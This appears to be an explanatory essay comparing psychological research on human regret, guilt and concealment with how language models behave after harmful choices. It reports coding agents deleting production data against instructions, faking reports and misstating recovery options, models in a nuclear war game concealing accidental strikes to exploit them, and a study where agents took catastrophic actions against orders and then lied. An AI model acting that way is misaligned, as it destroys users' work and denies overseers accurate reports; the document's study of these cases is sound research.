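# Do language models react as people do to harmful or irreversible results of their own choices?

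## How people react to harm they chose, and how a model is compared with them

Language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. Many now also work as agents that run commands, edit files and spend money on someone's behalf, and some of their choices turn out badly. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people react to their own choices. More recently, researchers have given models similar tasks and compared the answers. These experiments show what people and models say and do after a choice, but they cannot settle whether a model feels anything.

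### Six reactions to a bad choice

An office manager needs space on a shared drive, so she deletes an old folder that she could have archived. The next day she learns that it held the only copy of a colleague's records.

A person whose choice caused harm may feel regret, the reaction to learning that another available option would have turned out better. Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg, in *Learning From 'What Might Have Been'*, break regret into a picture of what happened, a sense of responsibility for it, and a picture of the better result a different action would have brought. Economists express much the same idea as a number. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) defines regret as the gap between what a player gets and what he believes he would have got had he chosen differently. A gambler who wins 10 but believes the other bet would have paid 50 has a regret of 40,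 even though he won.

If the drive had failed by itself overnight, the loss would be the same, but the manager would feel disappointment rather than regret, because no decision of hers would have prevented it. *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2007) borrows an example from the psychologist Janet Landman, in which the Tooth Fairy forgets a lost tooth, the child is disappointed, and the parents feel regret. The two reactions also lead to different behaviour. When Zeelenberg and Pieters studied customers after bad service, regret predicted a switch to another provider, while disappointment predicted complaints to the provider and to other people.

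Guilt is the reaction to having wronged or harmed someone, and in people it tends to prompt apology and repair. *Guilt and regret* (2004) distinguished the two emotions by who was harmed, with guilt following harm to others and regret following harm to oneself. In three studies reported in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans found that guilt mainly follows harm to others, but regret follows both kinds of harm. Someone who harms another person can therefore feel both emotions, and saying "I wish I hadn't done that" does not show which one they feel.

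The other four reactions are easier to observe from outside. Self-justification means changing one's beliefs, memory or account of events so that the past choice looks better, as when the manager decides that the records were out of date anyway. Escalation of commitment means putting more time or money into a failing course of action because one chose it, as in Barry Staw's investment experiment. If the manager deleted the folder to make room for a new filing system, and the system works badly, she spends another month on it. Concealment means hiding the choice or its result, by staying silent or falsely blaming a faulty disk. Repair means trying to undo or make up for the harm, such as by telling the colleague and rebuilding the records from old emails.

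Zeelenberg and Pieters noticed that customers with stronger regret tended to talk about it less, so silence can come from strong regret as well as from a lack of it. They also propose that people first try to undo the decision or its consequences, and that where they cannot, they manage, deny or suppress the regret. If that is right, people's reactions should depend a good deal on whether anything can still be undone.

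### Choices that cannot be undone

An outcome is irreversible if the chooser can no longer undo it. The best-known experiments on irreversible choices involved only a mild loss, giving up a photograph. In *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), Harvard students learned to print photographs, made two prints of scenes that meant something to them, and kept one and gave up the other. Some students could swap the prints during the next few days, while for others the choice was final. Over those days, preference for the kept print grew more among the students who couldn't swap than among those who could. A separate group, asked only to predict how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

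These students knew the terms before they picked, so the ones with a final choice may have picked with more care. The researchers ruled this out in an experiment with art posters. Students ranked nine posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. The experimenter told them only afterwards whether they could exchange their poster within a month. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice ranked their poster about 0.7 of a place higher than before, on average. Students who could exchange it showed no such rise. Yet when the researchers described both versions to 89 other people, 66.3% preferred the one with the exchange. Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people try to like what they cannot change, but put off doing so while they can still change it.

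This well-known finding rests on small samples and borderline results. Only 25 people in the photography study and 29 in the poster study experienced the outcome. The main results were p = .03 and p = .05, where p is the chance of a difference at least that large if reversibility had no effect, and .05 is the usual cutoff for significance. Other studies support the finding. *Re-evaluation of decision alternatives dependent upon the reversibility of a decision* (Frey, Kumpf and colleagues, 1984) had already found that people re-evaluated their options more as time passed after an irreversible choice, and less after a reversible one. *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction* (2022) found lower satisfaction after reversible personnel decisions among 130 participants and attributed this, based on questionnaires, to more thoughts about what might have been. A review, *Second Thoughts About Decision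 Reversibility* (2016), even called the earlier research unequivocal.

Whether people are happier with a final choice seems to depend on the person and the kind of choice. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* describes Rebecca Shiner's close repeat of Gilbert and Ebert's poster study, published in 2015, in which she sorted her students by decision style. Those who settle for a good enough option were happier with a final choice, while those who search for the best one were happier when they could still change it. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, found that reversibility lowered satisfaction when people chose on quality, and did so less when they chose on taste. That is hard to reconcile with Gilbert and Ebert's result, since a choice between art posters looks very much like a matter of taste.

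Having the option to reverse a choice is also different from using it. Kirkebøen, Vasaasen and Teigen (2013), in *Revisions and Regret*, had people play games against a computer and found much stronger regret among those who changed their minds, even when they ended up equally well off or better. Gilbert and Ebert had excluded the one student who asked for a swap, so their results don't show how people feel after changing their minds.

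A more serious qualification comes from a study of an outcome that people cared about. Summerville, in *The rush of regret*, surveyed 233 women within three days of learning whether a university sorority had offered them a place, and then again over three months. Each named a specific thing that might have gone better. The less a woman thought she could still correct it, the more she regretted it at first, whereas the poster results would suggest that irreversibility reduces regret.

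The two findings may describe different times after a loss. An irreparable loss could hurt most at first and only later lead people to make peace with it. Summerville's later surveys give this weak support at best. Regret faded a little faster where correction seemed impossible, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .06). Older work also suggests that timing matters. *When Flexibility Is Stable* summarises an experiment by the psychologist Elaine Walster on choices between jobs, in which people liked the rejected job more after four minutes, liked the chosen one more after fifteen, and showed no change after ninety. A researcher who compares a model with people after an irreversible choice therefore has to specify which people and how long after the choice.

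### What a choice is for a language model

The manager remembers deleting the folder, whereas a language model ordinarily relies on the transcript. Its context window, the text it can use when writing its next words, includes its own earlier answers. If the model writes that it picks option A and the user replies that A has failed, its next answer depends on the whole exchange, including its choice of A. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during the conversation. Some systems also drop the model's working notes from earlier turns, which leaves the choice in the context window without the reasons for it.

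A model's past is easy to fake, and experiments differ in how much of it is real. In one design, the model is given options, makes its own choice, and learns the result later in the same conversation or task. In another, the prompt only states that the model put money into a certain division last year. In a third, the model plays a character with a history and motives, such as a general who ordered a strike.

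Only a design in which the model really chooses can test how it reacts to its own choices, but the results may reflect preferences it already had. Psychologists have met this problem in experiments that go back to 1956, in which people rate some items, choose between two of them and rate them again. The chosen item's rating rises and the rejected one's falls. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen pointed out that imprecise ratings can produce this pattern as a statistical artefact. Someone who gives two holidays the same score and then picks one probably liked it slightly better all along, and the second rating can reflect that earlier preference even if choosing changed nothing.

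*Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* tested for this by adding a control in which people chose after both ratings. The gap between chosen and rejected destinations still widened more when people chose between the two ratings, so the human effect is not entirely an artefact. A model that picks A and later praises A raises the same doubt, because whatever led it to pick A may also lead it to praise A. One way to check is to ask the same question in a fresh conversation that contains no choice. Another is to let the model choose and then decide at random how the choice turns out or whether it can be undone, as in the poster study.

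Researchers can avoid the trap by telling the model that it made a choice, because they can then assign the choice at random. But the model may only be working out what somebody in that position would say. When it is given a persona, that is plainly its task. A model that writes convincingly as a remorseful general has shown that it knows about remorseful generals, which it could have learned from the many examples in its training text.

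### How close a match has to be

The claim that a model reproduces the human pattern can mean several things, and the weakest is that it uses similar words. For example, a model that has deleted a folder might write that it is deeply sorry. A model can learn this wording from human text, so the apology alone is little evidence of how the bad outcome changed the model.

A comparison is more informative if it checks whether an experimental change moves the model's answers in the same direction as people's. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* did this for an older GPT model, comparing each effect with the original human studies and with Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated them. All three sets of results agreed that those who choose an option tend to overestimate how many others would choose it. Calling people consumers lowered trust in both human samples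 but not in the model's answers. One original study had linked structured events to a greater willingness to pursue goals, but neither the repeat nor the model showed the link, so whether the model failed there depends on which human study it is compared with. Where the model does agree with people, the reason may be that its training text described the famous experiment.

A model's ratings can shift by as much as people's and still fail a test of similar effect size, because researchers often calculate effect size by dividing the difference between two group averages by the spread of individual answers. If people's ratings typically differ by one point, a shift of half a point gives an effect size of 0.5, which is moderate. If repeated runs of a model differ by only a tenth of a point, the same shift gives 5, which is enormous.

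The most demanding standard is that a model's reactions depend on the same conditions as people's. Regret should arise only when the chooser passed up a better option and the choice was their own. *Experience of regret is unaffected by concurrent working memory load* (FitzGibbon, Putt and colleagues, 2024) used a gambling task that separates regret from disappointment. Participants choose between two wheels of fortune. On some trials they see only their own wheel stop, and can be disappointed that it did not pay more. On others they also see what the rejected wheel would have paid, and feeling worse because it did better counts as regret. The paper also describes a variant in which the computer picks the wheel, so the same losses count as disappointment. Researchers could give a model both versions.

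Without such a control, a model that calls its own decision poor after a bad result may simply be judging it as people judge a stranger's decision. People judge decisions by their results even when the decisions are not theirs. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this with 692 people who rated medical decisions in written scenarios. They rated the same decision higher when it ended well.

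People do not always feel more regret when they feel more responsible, as the definition of regret would imply. In the sorority study, women who thought they had had more control over the overall outcome reported less regret about it, and control made no difference to regret about the specific incident. Summerville suggests that some of them may have denied responsibility for a bad result, a form of self-justification that would both relieve their regret and hide it. A model that showed no effect of responsibility could therefore still resemble some people.

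### Where the human figures come from

A human baseline consists of results from people who did the same task as the model or a closely similar one. Hardly any such results exist for real catastrophes, because no ethics board would approve an experiment in which volunteers wiped a company's records or started a war. The few people who have made such decisions were not randomly assigned to their circumstances, and many had legal or political reasons to be careful about what they said afterwards. Researchers therefore rely on laboratory games, imagined scenarios and recollections.

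Games like the two wheels offer real choices and tight control, but only a few points are at stake. Asking players about their feelings can also disturb what is being measured. Petrova and colleagues had people pick fruit from three trees, each with a different chance of yielding a ripe one. Those who had to report their regret early in the game went on to do worse than those who reported it later or never. The problem is obvious with a model, because the question and its answer stay in the context window and become part of the input for everything it writes afterward.

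People recall real losses, but their memories of them change over time. In Summerville's surveys, the women's average rating of how much control they had had over the same event rose from 4.20 to 4.91 on a seven-point scale within three months. A regret that someone recalls years later may have been strong at first and then faded, or moderate throughout, and a researcher cannot tell which from a single interview.

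Imagined scenarios are the easiest to give to a model word for word, and they can describe a disaster of any scale. Gilbert and Ebert's result also applies most strongly to them. Their forecasters saw the same prints and posters as everyone else, but still mispredicted how a final choice would change how much they liked them. People who imagine having ordered an evacuation too late may be just as wrong about how they would react. If a model's answers match theirs, it has matched a prediction about human reactions, and the actual reactions could be quite different.

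## Coding agents that deleted their users' data

Since mid-2025, several coding agents, models that work directly on a programmer's files, have accidentally deleted their users' data. In these incidents the agent chose the command itself and the loss was real. The evidence is poor because most of it comes from posts by the affected users, who chose which parts of the conversation to share.

### The Replit deletion

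Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he set out to build an app in 30 days with Replit's coding agent. Gil follows his posts about the project day by day in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. By the fourth day the agent was overwriting the app to fix bugs, producing fake reports and adding invented people to the database. On the seventh day it admitted to being "lazy and deceptive" and apologised for doing what Lemkin had explicitly told it not to do.

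On the eighth day, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database despite a code freeze, an order to leave the working system unchanged. Fortune reported the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin seems to have suspected the deletion before the agent told him. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reproduces a post in which he threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since his last session.

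When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" at what looked like an empty database, run commands without permission and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and added, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." Lemkin had been posting about the project for about a week, so "months of work" almost certainly doesn't refer to the app, though it might refer to the records.

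The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback to an earlier state was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked. By then the false claim had spread, and Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent instead of relying on its answer.

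Lemkin accused the agent of hiding the deletion and lying about it. The rollback claim is weak evidence of this, since it made the damage look worse than it was. The fake reports and test results are better evidence of concealment, but Gil and The Register say these came before the deletion, when they covered up ordinary bugs.

The apologies did not lead to better behaviour either. The agent apologised on the seventh day and deleted the database on the eighth. On 20 July, in its first exchange of the day, it broke another code freeze. A person who did this would seem not to have meant the apology, but the agent may have started the 20 July session without the earlier conversation in its context window. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes to the software, including automatic separation of test databases from live ones and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

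### Four more losses

Days after the Replit deletion, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the agent tried to create the new folder, did not notice that this had failed, and moved the files to a folder that did not exist. The database's own entry, *Incident 1178*, records that these moves overwrote all but one file.

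LatestLY reports that Gupta found the original folder empty and asked for his files back. The agent tried to restore them, failed, and wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." It correctly traced the loss to the missing folder. But it also wrote that the files had gone to an "unknown location", according to the statement reposted in Creative Collaboration's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025). The moves had actually overwritten them.

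The most widely quoted statement came from an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026 he was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains, without knowing that it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, a single request erased the live database and the backups stored with it.

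Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent admitted that it had guessed, without checking or reading Railway's documentation, that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had deleted something without being asked. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. It also described deleting a database volume as the most destructive and irreversible action possible.

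Railway recovered the database within days. Abdelwahab reported the recovery for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described it as apparently complete. Some press accounts contain errors. For example, Mallett (2026) states in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model.

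In the two later cases, the agent itself reported the damage. In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a tool that empties a scratch database before using it, but gave it the live database instead. This affected all 22 tables. The account comes from *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian news site based on the developer's Reddit post. The agent had been sending routine progress reports when it wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was gone, that the agent was to blame and that it had to tell him at once. The developer could recover most of the information, partly from backups.

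In September 2026 another developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds while he was using it to repair software for analysing stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had told it to work only on copies, and the first ten of eleven jobs went well. In the last job the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project, and it wrote its own script to delete the old one. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains that the old copy contained 614 links that look like ordinary Windows folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and also destroyed the local record of past versions. The developer had no current copy elsewhere, and nobody has independently confirmed how much he lost.

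After the script finished, the agent told the user to stop and read, and added, "I broke something." The message came too late to prevent the deletion, but it could still have helped, because continuing to use a disk can overwrite deleted files that could otherwise be recovered.

| Incident | Did the agent report the loss unasked? | Cause it gave | How it blamed itself | What it wrote about recovery | What it did next |
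|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Apparently not; it admitted the deletion when questioned | It "panicked" at a database that looked empty | "Catastrophic failure on my part" | Impossible, which was false | Broke another code freeze on 20 July |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | No, the user found the folder empty | It had failed to create the new folder | "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" | Irreversible | Unknown; it had already tried to restore the files |
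| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 | Unknown; its explanation answered a question | It guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | "I violated every principle I was given" | Called such deletions irreversible, but Railway restored the data | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Wrote that it was to blame | Unknown | Unknown; it had stopped to check the damage before reporting |
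| Claude Code, September 2026 | Yes, after the script had finished | Unknown; the developer traced the loss to the folder links | "I broke something" | Unknown | Told the developer to stop and read |

### Are these confessions?

Crane called the PocketOS reply a confession and described it as the agent "on the record, in writing". Tom's Hardware inferred from it that the agent "knew" it was in the wrong. The reply's tone is hard to judge. Tom's Hardware found it "pretty unhinged", while PC Gamer described the agent as admitting its fault "cheerfully".

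One reason for doubt is that the agents wrote their longest and most emotional statements in reply to users. Lemkin, Gupta and Crane all knew that something had gone badly wrong by the time their agents wrote these replies, and at least Lemkin was openly angry. Crane asked why the agent did it, which presupposes that it did and had a reason. Lemkin went further and asked the Replit agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. A model that continues such a conversation in the expected way will write something contrite, whatever happened earlier. Researchers can test how much of the contrition comes from the question by asking the same question of an agent that did nothing wrong, as controlled studies of false blame do.

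This doubt does not apply to the two agents that reported a loss before the user had noticed it, as guilt often leads people to do. But a company could also train a model directly to do this because it is useful, so the behaviour does not show how the model acquired it. The incidents from 2025 and 2026 involve different models, tools and users, so they do not show that agents became more forthcoming. Not all the accounts from 2026 are so dramatic. One agent's reply was "Sorry, typo", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

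When an agent explains a deletion afterwards, it writes new text based on the instructions, commands and output that remain in its context window. Anyone who read that record could have written most of the PocketOS reply, because the record shows that nobody had asked for a deletion, that the agent had not opened the documentation, and that it had broken a written rule.

The claim that the agent "guessed" is different, because it describes what led to the command. The record would support the claim if the agent wrote before acting that the deletion would affect only the test environment, but Crane's post includes no such passage. For this reason, Futurism warned that his account relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis and is not entirely reliable.

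The Replit agent's claim that it "panicked" is even weaker evidence. In a person, panic involves a racing heart and narrowed attention, and it can explain a rash act. Nothing in the published exchanges from before the deletion shows an equivalent state in the model. The model may have used the word because it was trained on many stories in which someone sees an empty screen and does something stupid.

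An explanation of this kind depends little on whether the model deleted the data itself. Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* reproduces a Reddit post in which Claude uses the user's log to identify the command that erased his home directory. Claude attributes the mistake to "the Claude Code instance", as if reviewing a colleague's work, but the same passage in the first person would read as a confession.

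Agents that write in the first person don't always accept the whole blame either. Saw_Moe, in *Claude deleted my one week work!*, quotes an agent that admitted "a critical mistake" but then wrote that the command it had run "went rogue". A psychologist might suspect self-justification if a person said this, but in a single message from a model, both phrases are just as likely to be common ways of describing a computer fault.

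Some of the agents' checkable statements were also wrong. The Replit agent was wrong about the rollback, and the Gemini agent was wrong about where the files had gone. The PocketOS agent had better grounds for calling its deletion irreversible, because Railway's interface offered no way to undo it, but the company had off-site copies. If agents make errors about files and backups, their statements about their own motives, which nobody can check in the same way, deserve no more trust.

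### Which cases become news

These incidents reached the press partly because of what the agents wrote. Crane put the confession in his title, and most headlines about the other cases quote the agent. Reporters would probably have ignored an agent that deleted a folder and said so briefly and plainly, and they would not have heard about a loss that an agent successfully concealed. Nobody knows how many other deletions took place in the same period or what the agents wrote after them, so the share of agents that blame themselves is unknown.

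Headlines can also add remorse to an agent's words. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes Claude Code as apologising for the 48,000 files, but Antipov and InternetUA quote only a warning and an admission from the agent.

There is no comparable group of people. Engineers also delete live databases by mistake, but nobody has collected their first messages afterwards under matching conditions. Unlike an engineer, an agent has no job or reputation to lose by accepting blame, and that difference alone could make its statements more sweeping than a person's.

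People disagreed about who was at fault in these incidents. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway for poor safeguards. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made clear which level of access to choose. Reddit users blamed the developer who lost 48,000 files for keeping no remote copy, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Grigorev, a user in a separate Claude Code incident, told Fortune (2026) that he hoped people would learn from his mistakes. In the reply Crane quotes, the PocketOS agent mentions neither the token's excessive permissions nor the missing confirmation step. Its account sounds more candid than Crane's but covers the causes less completely.

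### Whether agents stop after a mistake

Abdelwahab proposed that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and can make things worse. This difference doesn't depend on what either of them writes. He offered no data for either claim, and he was writing for a company whose interface had just let an agent erase a customer's database.

Some of the five cases fit Vanlightly's description and others don't. The Gemini agent fits it, since it kept trying to move files out of a folder that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 stopped, checked the damage and told the developer, as Vanlightly expects a person to do. The Replit agent made the opposite mistake from the Gemini agent by declaring the data unrecoverable when a rollback would have worked. Vanlightly groups the Replit and Gemini incidents together as failures to recover, but they called for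 different abilities. Gupta needed the Gemini agent to restore overwritten files, while Lemkin's Replit agent had to try a feature he already had.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined a related question, whether models change course when there are signs that they are acting on real systems. In four security tests, the instructions given to Claude models described a simulation, but a misconfiguration let the models break into real outside systems. Anthropic judged that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in those four cases.

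### When the loss can be undone

In Gilbert and Ebert's studies, people reacted differently to choices they could reverse and choices they could not. These incidents don't show whether agents do too, because each agent faced only one loss and nobody can rerun the session with a way to undo the deletion.

Railway accidentally created the two conditions an experiment would need. Until the week of the PocketOS deletion, volumes deleted through its website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through its API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

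A researcher could build two copies of such a system, let an agent make the same mistake in each, and randomly assign whether the deletion is final. The researcher would then record whether the agent reports the loss, whether it tries to repair it, and how it describes its own part in it.

In the Replit case, the agent wrote that the data was permanently lost when it was recoverable, so an experiment that varied only the real state of the backups could miss what the agent's reaction depended on. Researchers would also have to vary what the agent reads about recovery and include runs in which that information is false.

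## Simulated nuclear crises and other catastrophic decisions

A coding agent that deletes a database does real harm, but each incident happens only once and leaves an incomplete record. In a simulation, researchers can put a model in charge of a nuclear-armed country and save everything it writes after each decision. The harm is imaginary, however, and most researchers designed these studies to find out whether a model would attack, so the evidence on what it does afterwards is largely a by-product.

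*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation in which models ran countries for 14 turns. The models occasionally chose nuclear action, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. A larger tournament from 2026 shows more of the aftermath, because its games could continue for many turns after a strike.

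### How the crisis game works

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The prompts describe President Alpha as cautious, intellectual and worried about looking weak, and Premier Beta as an unpredictable risk-taker who likes dramatic gestures. A nuclear strike in this game is the model's own choice, since the model picks it from a list and sees the result on later turns, but the model makes and explains that choice in character.

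In each turn, the model first reflects on the situation, the rival's credibility and its own ability to forecast. It then predicts the rival's next move. Finally, it chooses a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which may differ from the signal, and writes a statement reconciling the action with its forecast. The text from each phase is included word for word in the next. Both sides move at the same time.

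The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres. Payne assigned each action a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. He assigned 450 to limited nuclear use, a tactical strike on a military target.

Under the game's scoring, the side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory, and it gains more when the gap between the two sides' actions is larger. A large enough lead wins the game. Threats to destroy cities count in full only after a side has used a nuclear weapon, so the first strike increases the value of later threats. A side that responds to a strike with restraint will usually lose territory.

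### How often the rival backed down

The rival de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which include announcements and threats. For actions at or above the level of nuclear use, Payne's main text gives 18%, but a table in the appendix lists 4 of 28 cases, or 14%. Payne does not explain the difference. If both figures are based on the same 28 turns, they differ by one case, since 5 out of 28 is 18%.

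There are too few cases to settle much. Even if the 28 turns were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 33%, and turns from the same game are not independent.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it threatened cities or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
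| Games in which its action became full nuclear war | 0% | 7%, by choice | 14%, by accident |
| Turns at the level of nuclear use that had a following turn | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Times the rival then de-escalated | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's strikes may have worked better because its earlier restraint made them unexpected. But GPT-5.2 made only seven attempts, two of which succeeded, so chance would explain the difference just as well.

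A rival that "de-escalated" reduced its violence without conceding anything. The list of actions included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return all its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

Payne's descriptions of nuclear escalation as "near-universal" and tactical nuclear use as "less common" are compatible. "Near-universal" refers to the 20 out of 21 games (95%) in which at least one side reached the level of nuclear use. The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. "Less common" compares nuclear use with nuclear signalling, which occurred in every game. The rates for single models are lower than 95% because a game counts even if only one side reaches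 the level of nuclear use.

Even the 95% may overstate how often anyone fired a weapon, because it covers every action with a value of 450 or more. Two of those actions, a threat against major cities and a final warning, involve no explosion. On three occasions a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

### What the attacker did next

Payne does not report how often the side that used a nuclear weapon went further on its next turn, but individual games show that it could happen. In one scenario, intelligence reports warned of an imminent first strike. By turn 4, according to Gemini's reasoning, GPT-5.2 had been stepping up its nuclear attacks while issuing final warnings. Gemini responded with the tournament's only deliberate choice of full nuclear war. Claude often escalated to threatening cities but never attacked them.

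The most extreme acts came on the final turn, when the model no longer had to respond to the result, so these games cannot show regret or repair. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times on the last turn and because the game's accident rule had made its chosen action more severe. In a contest over mineral deposits, it waited until turn 15, the last one, to launch a limited strike, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and it won.

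A model that escalates further may just be responding to the scoring, which favours the more aggressive side. Military escalation is therefore different from escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it.

The tournament also cannot show whether models react differently when an outcome is irreversible, as people did in Gilbert and Ebert's studies with prints and posters. Models could win back territory, and the lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games, but no version of the game let a side undo its nuclear attack.

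Some of these gaps are easy to fill because Payne has published the code and full results. Anyone could count what each attacker did on the next turn and compare it with turns when the same model was equally far behind but had not attacked.

### Accidents that the models kept secret

The accident rule comes closest to testing how a model reacts when it does more harm than it intended. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps more severe. The game told that side the change was unintended, but the rival saw only the resulting action. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

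The prompts invited the models to consider telling the rival about an accident, but none ever told it. Several looked for an advantage instead. Gemini concluded that its rival now thought it more reckless than it was, and wrote, "I will leverage this 'madman' perception to solidify my territorial gains." GPT-5.2 reasoned similarly after its own accident. In one game, Claude worried that its accident had revealed how reluctant it was to escalate on purpose.

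Guilt tends to make people try to repair the harm they caused, and explaining the accident would have been an easy first step. Rivals had no other way of knowing that the harm was unintended, and they treated accidents as deliberate aggression. Still, the models' silence is weak evidence that they lack anything like guilt, since human players might have kept quiet too. The models were playing leaders in a contest where a frightening reputation can be useful, and a rival might not have believed the explanation anyway.

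The accidents offer an unusual way to separate a choice from its result. Two models can choose the same strike for the same reasons, and one outcome can then turn out worse by chance. A researcher could compare the models' next moves, but would have to match cases by accident probability, because it rose with the risk of miscalculation the model had reported.

### How the models explained themselves

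In the passages Payne quotes, the models discuss nuclear strikes mainly in terms of credibility, territory and advantage. After one side had crossed the nuclear threshold, Gemini wrote that "this changes the strategic calculus but does not end it". In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that its rival had already shown it was willing to use nuclear weapons, and concluded that Claude had to press its own advantage.

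The game required models to justify their choices every turn, so it isn't safe to read these statements as self-justification, as we might if a person talked like this after ordering a strike. A model had to explain why the stakes made the risk acceptable if it acted at least as aggressively as it expected its rival to act, or why its choice was the best strategy if it acted less aggressively. Neither instruction was about whether an earlier choice had been a mistake.

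Many of the models' reasons also came straight from the prompts. In the alliance scenario, each leader reads that backing down will cause allies to defect. In another scenario, they read that appearing weak will speed up their country's decline. The models then gave these as reasons for not backing down. Claude referred to the line "this opportunity may not come again" as an instruction.

The model writes its assessment before it acts, and the text is in its context when it chooses, so the assessment cannot be an explanation made up afterwards, as the statements that coding agents wrote after deleting data could be. But the same assessment could lead to different actions. In one game Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another it described an extremely dangerous spiral and then chose multiple nuclear strikes, arguing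 that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked.

GPT-5.2 came closest to expressing a moral limit. When it chose several tactical strikes near the end of a game about the survival of its government, it described them as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned them into an attack that included population centres. The game ended before the model's next turn, so we don't know how it would have reacted.

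### Asking an agent about a catastrophe it caused

*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) included someone who asks the model questions, whereas a model in the crisis game answers only to its rival. The study ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, in scenarios where an agent could cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disaster. The scenarios put the agent's aim of being helpful in conflict with its aims of being harmless and honest.

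The evaluation tests in three stages whether an agent takes a catastrophic action without anyone deliberately steering it toward one, whether instructions or a superior's orders stop it, and whether it tells the truth when asked about the action. Xu and colleagues found that agents could take such actions on their own initiative, sometimes against orders, and could then deceive the person asking. Models with stronger reasoning often did worse.

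The questioning stage tests for concealment more directly than most of the real incidents do, because the researchers know exactly what the agent did and the agent has a record of it in its context window. A denial would contradict that record. The Replit agent's wrong claim about the rollback, by contrast, might have been an ordinary error.

The deception in these simulations also makes the long confessions from several coding agents weaker evidence that models admit the harm they cause. One difference that could matter is that Lemkin and Crane already knew about the damage when they questioned their agents, so a denial would have been pointless.

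An agent that has taken a drastic step to complete its mission may lie because the truth would endanger the mission, rather than to avoid blame. The results also cover only agents that caused a catastrophe, since only they can be asked about having done so. Agents that held back might have been more honest. Researchers could test whether responsibility itself makes an agent less truthful by asking the same question of agents that had watched another agent take the action.

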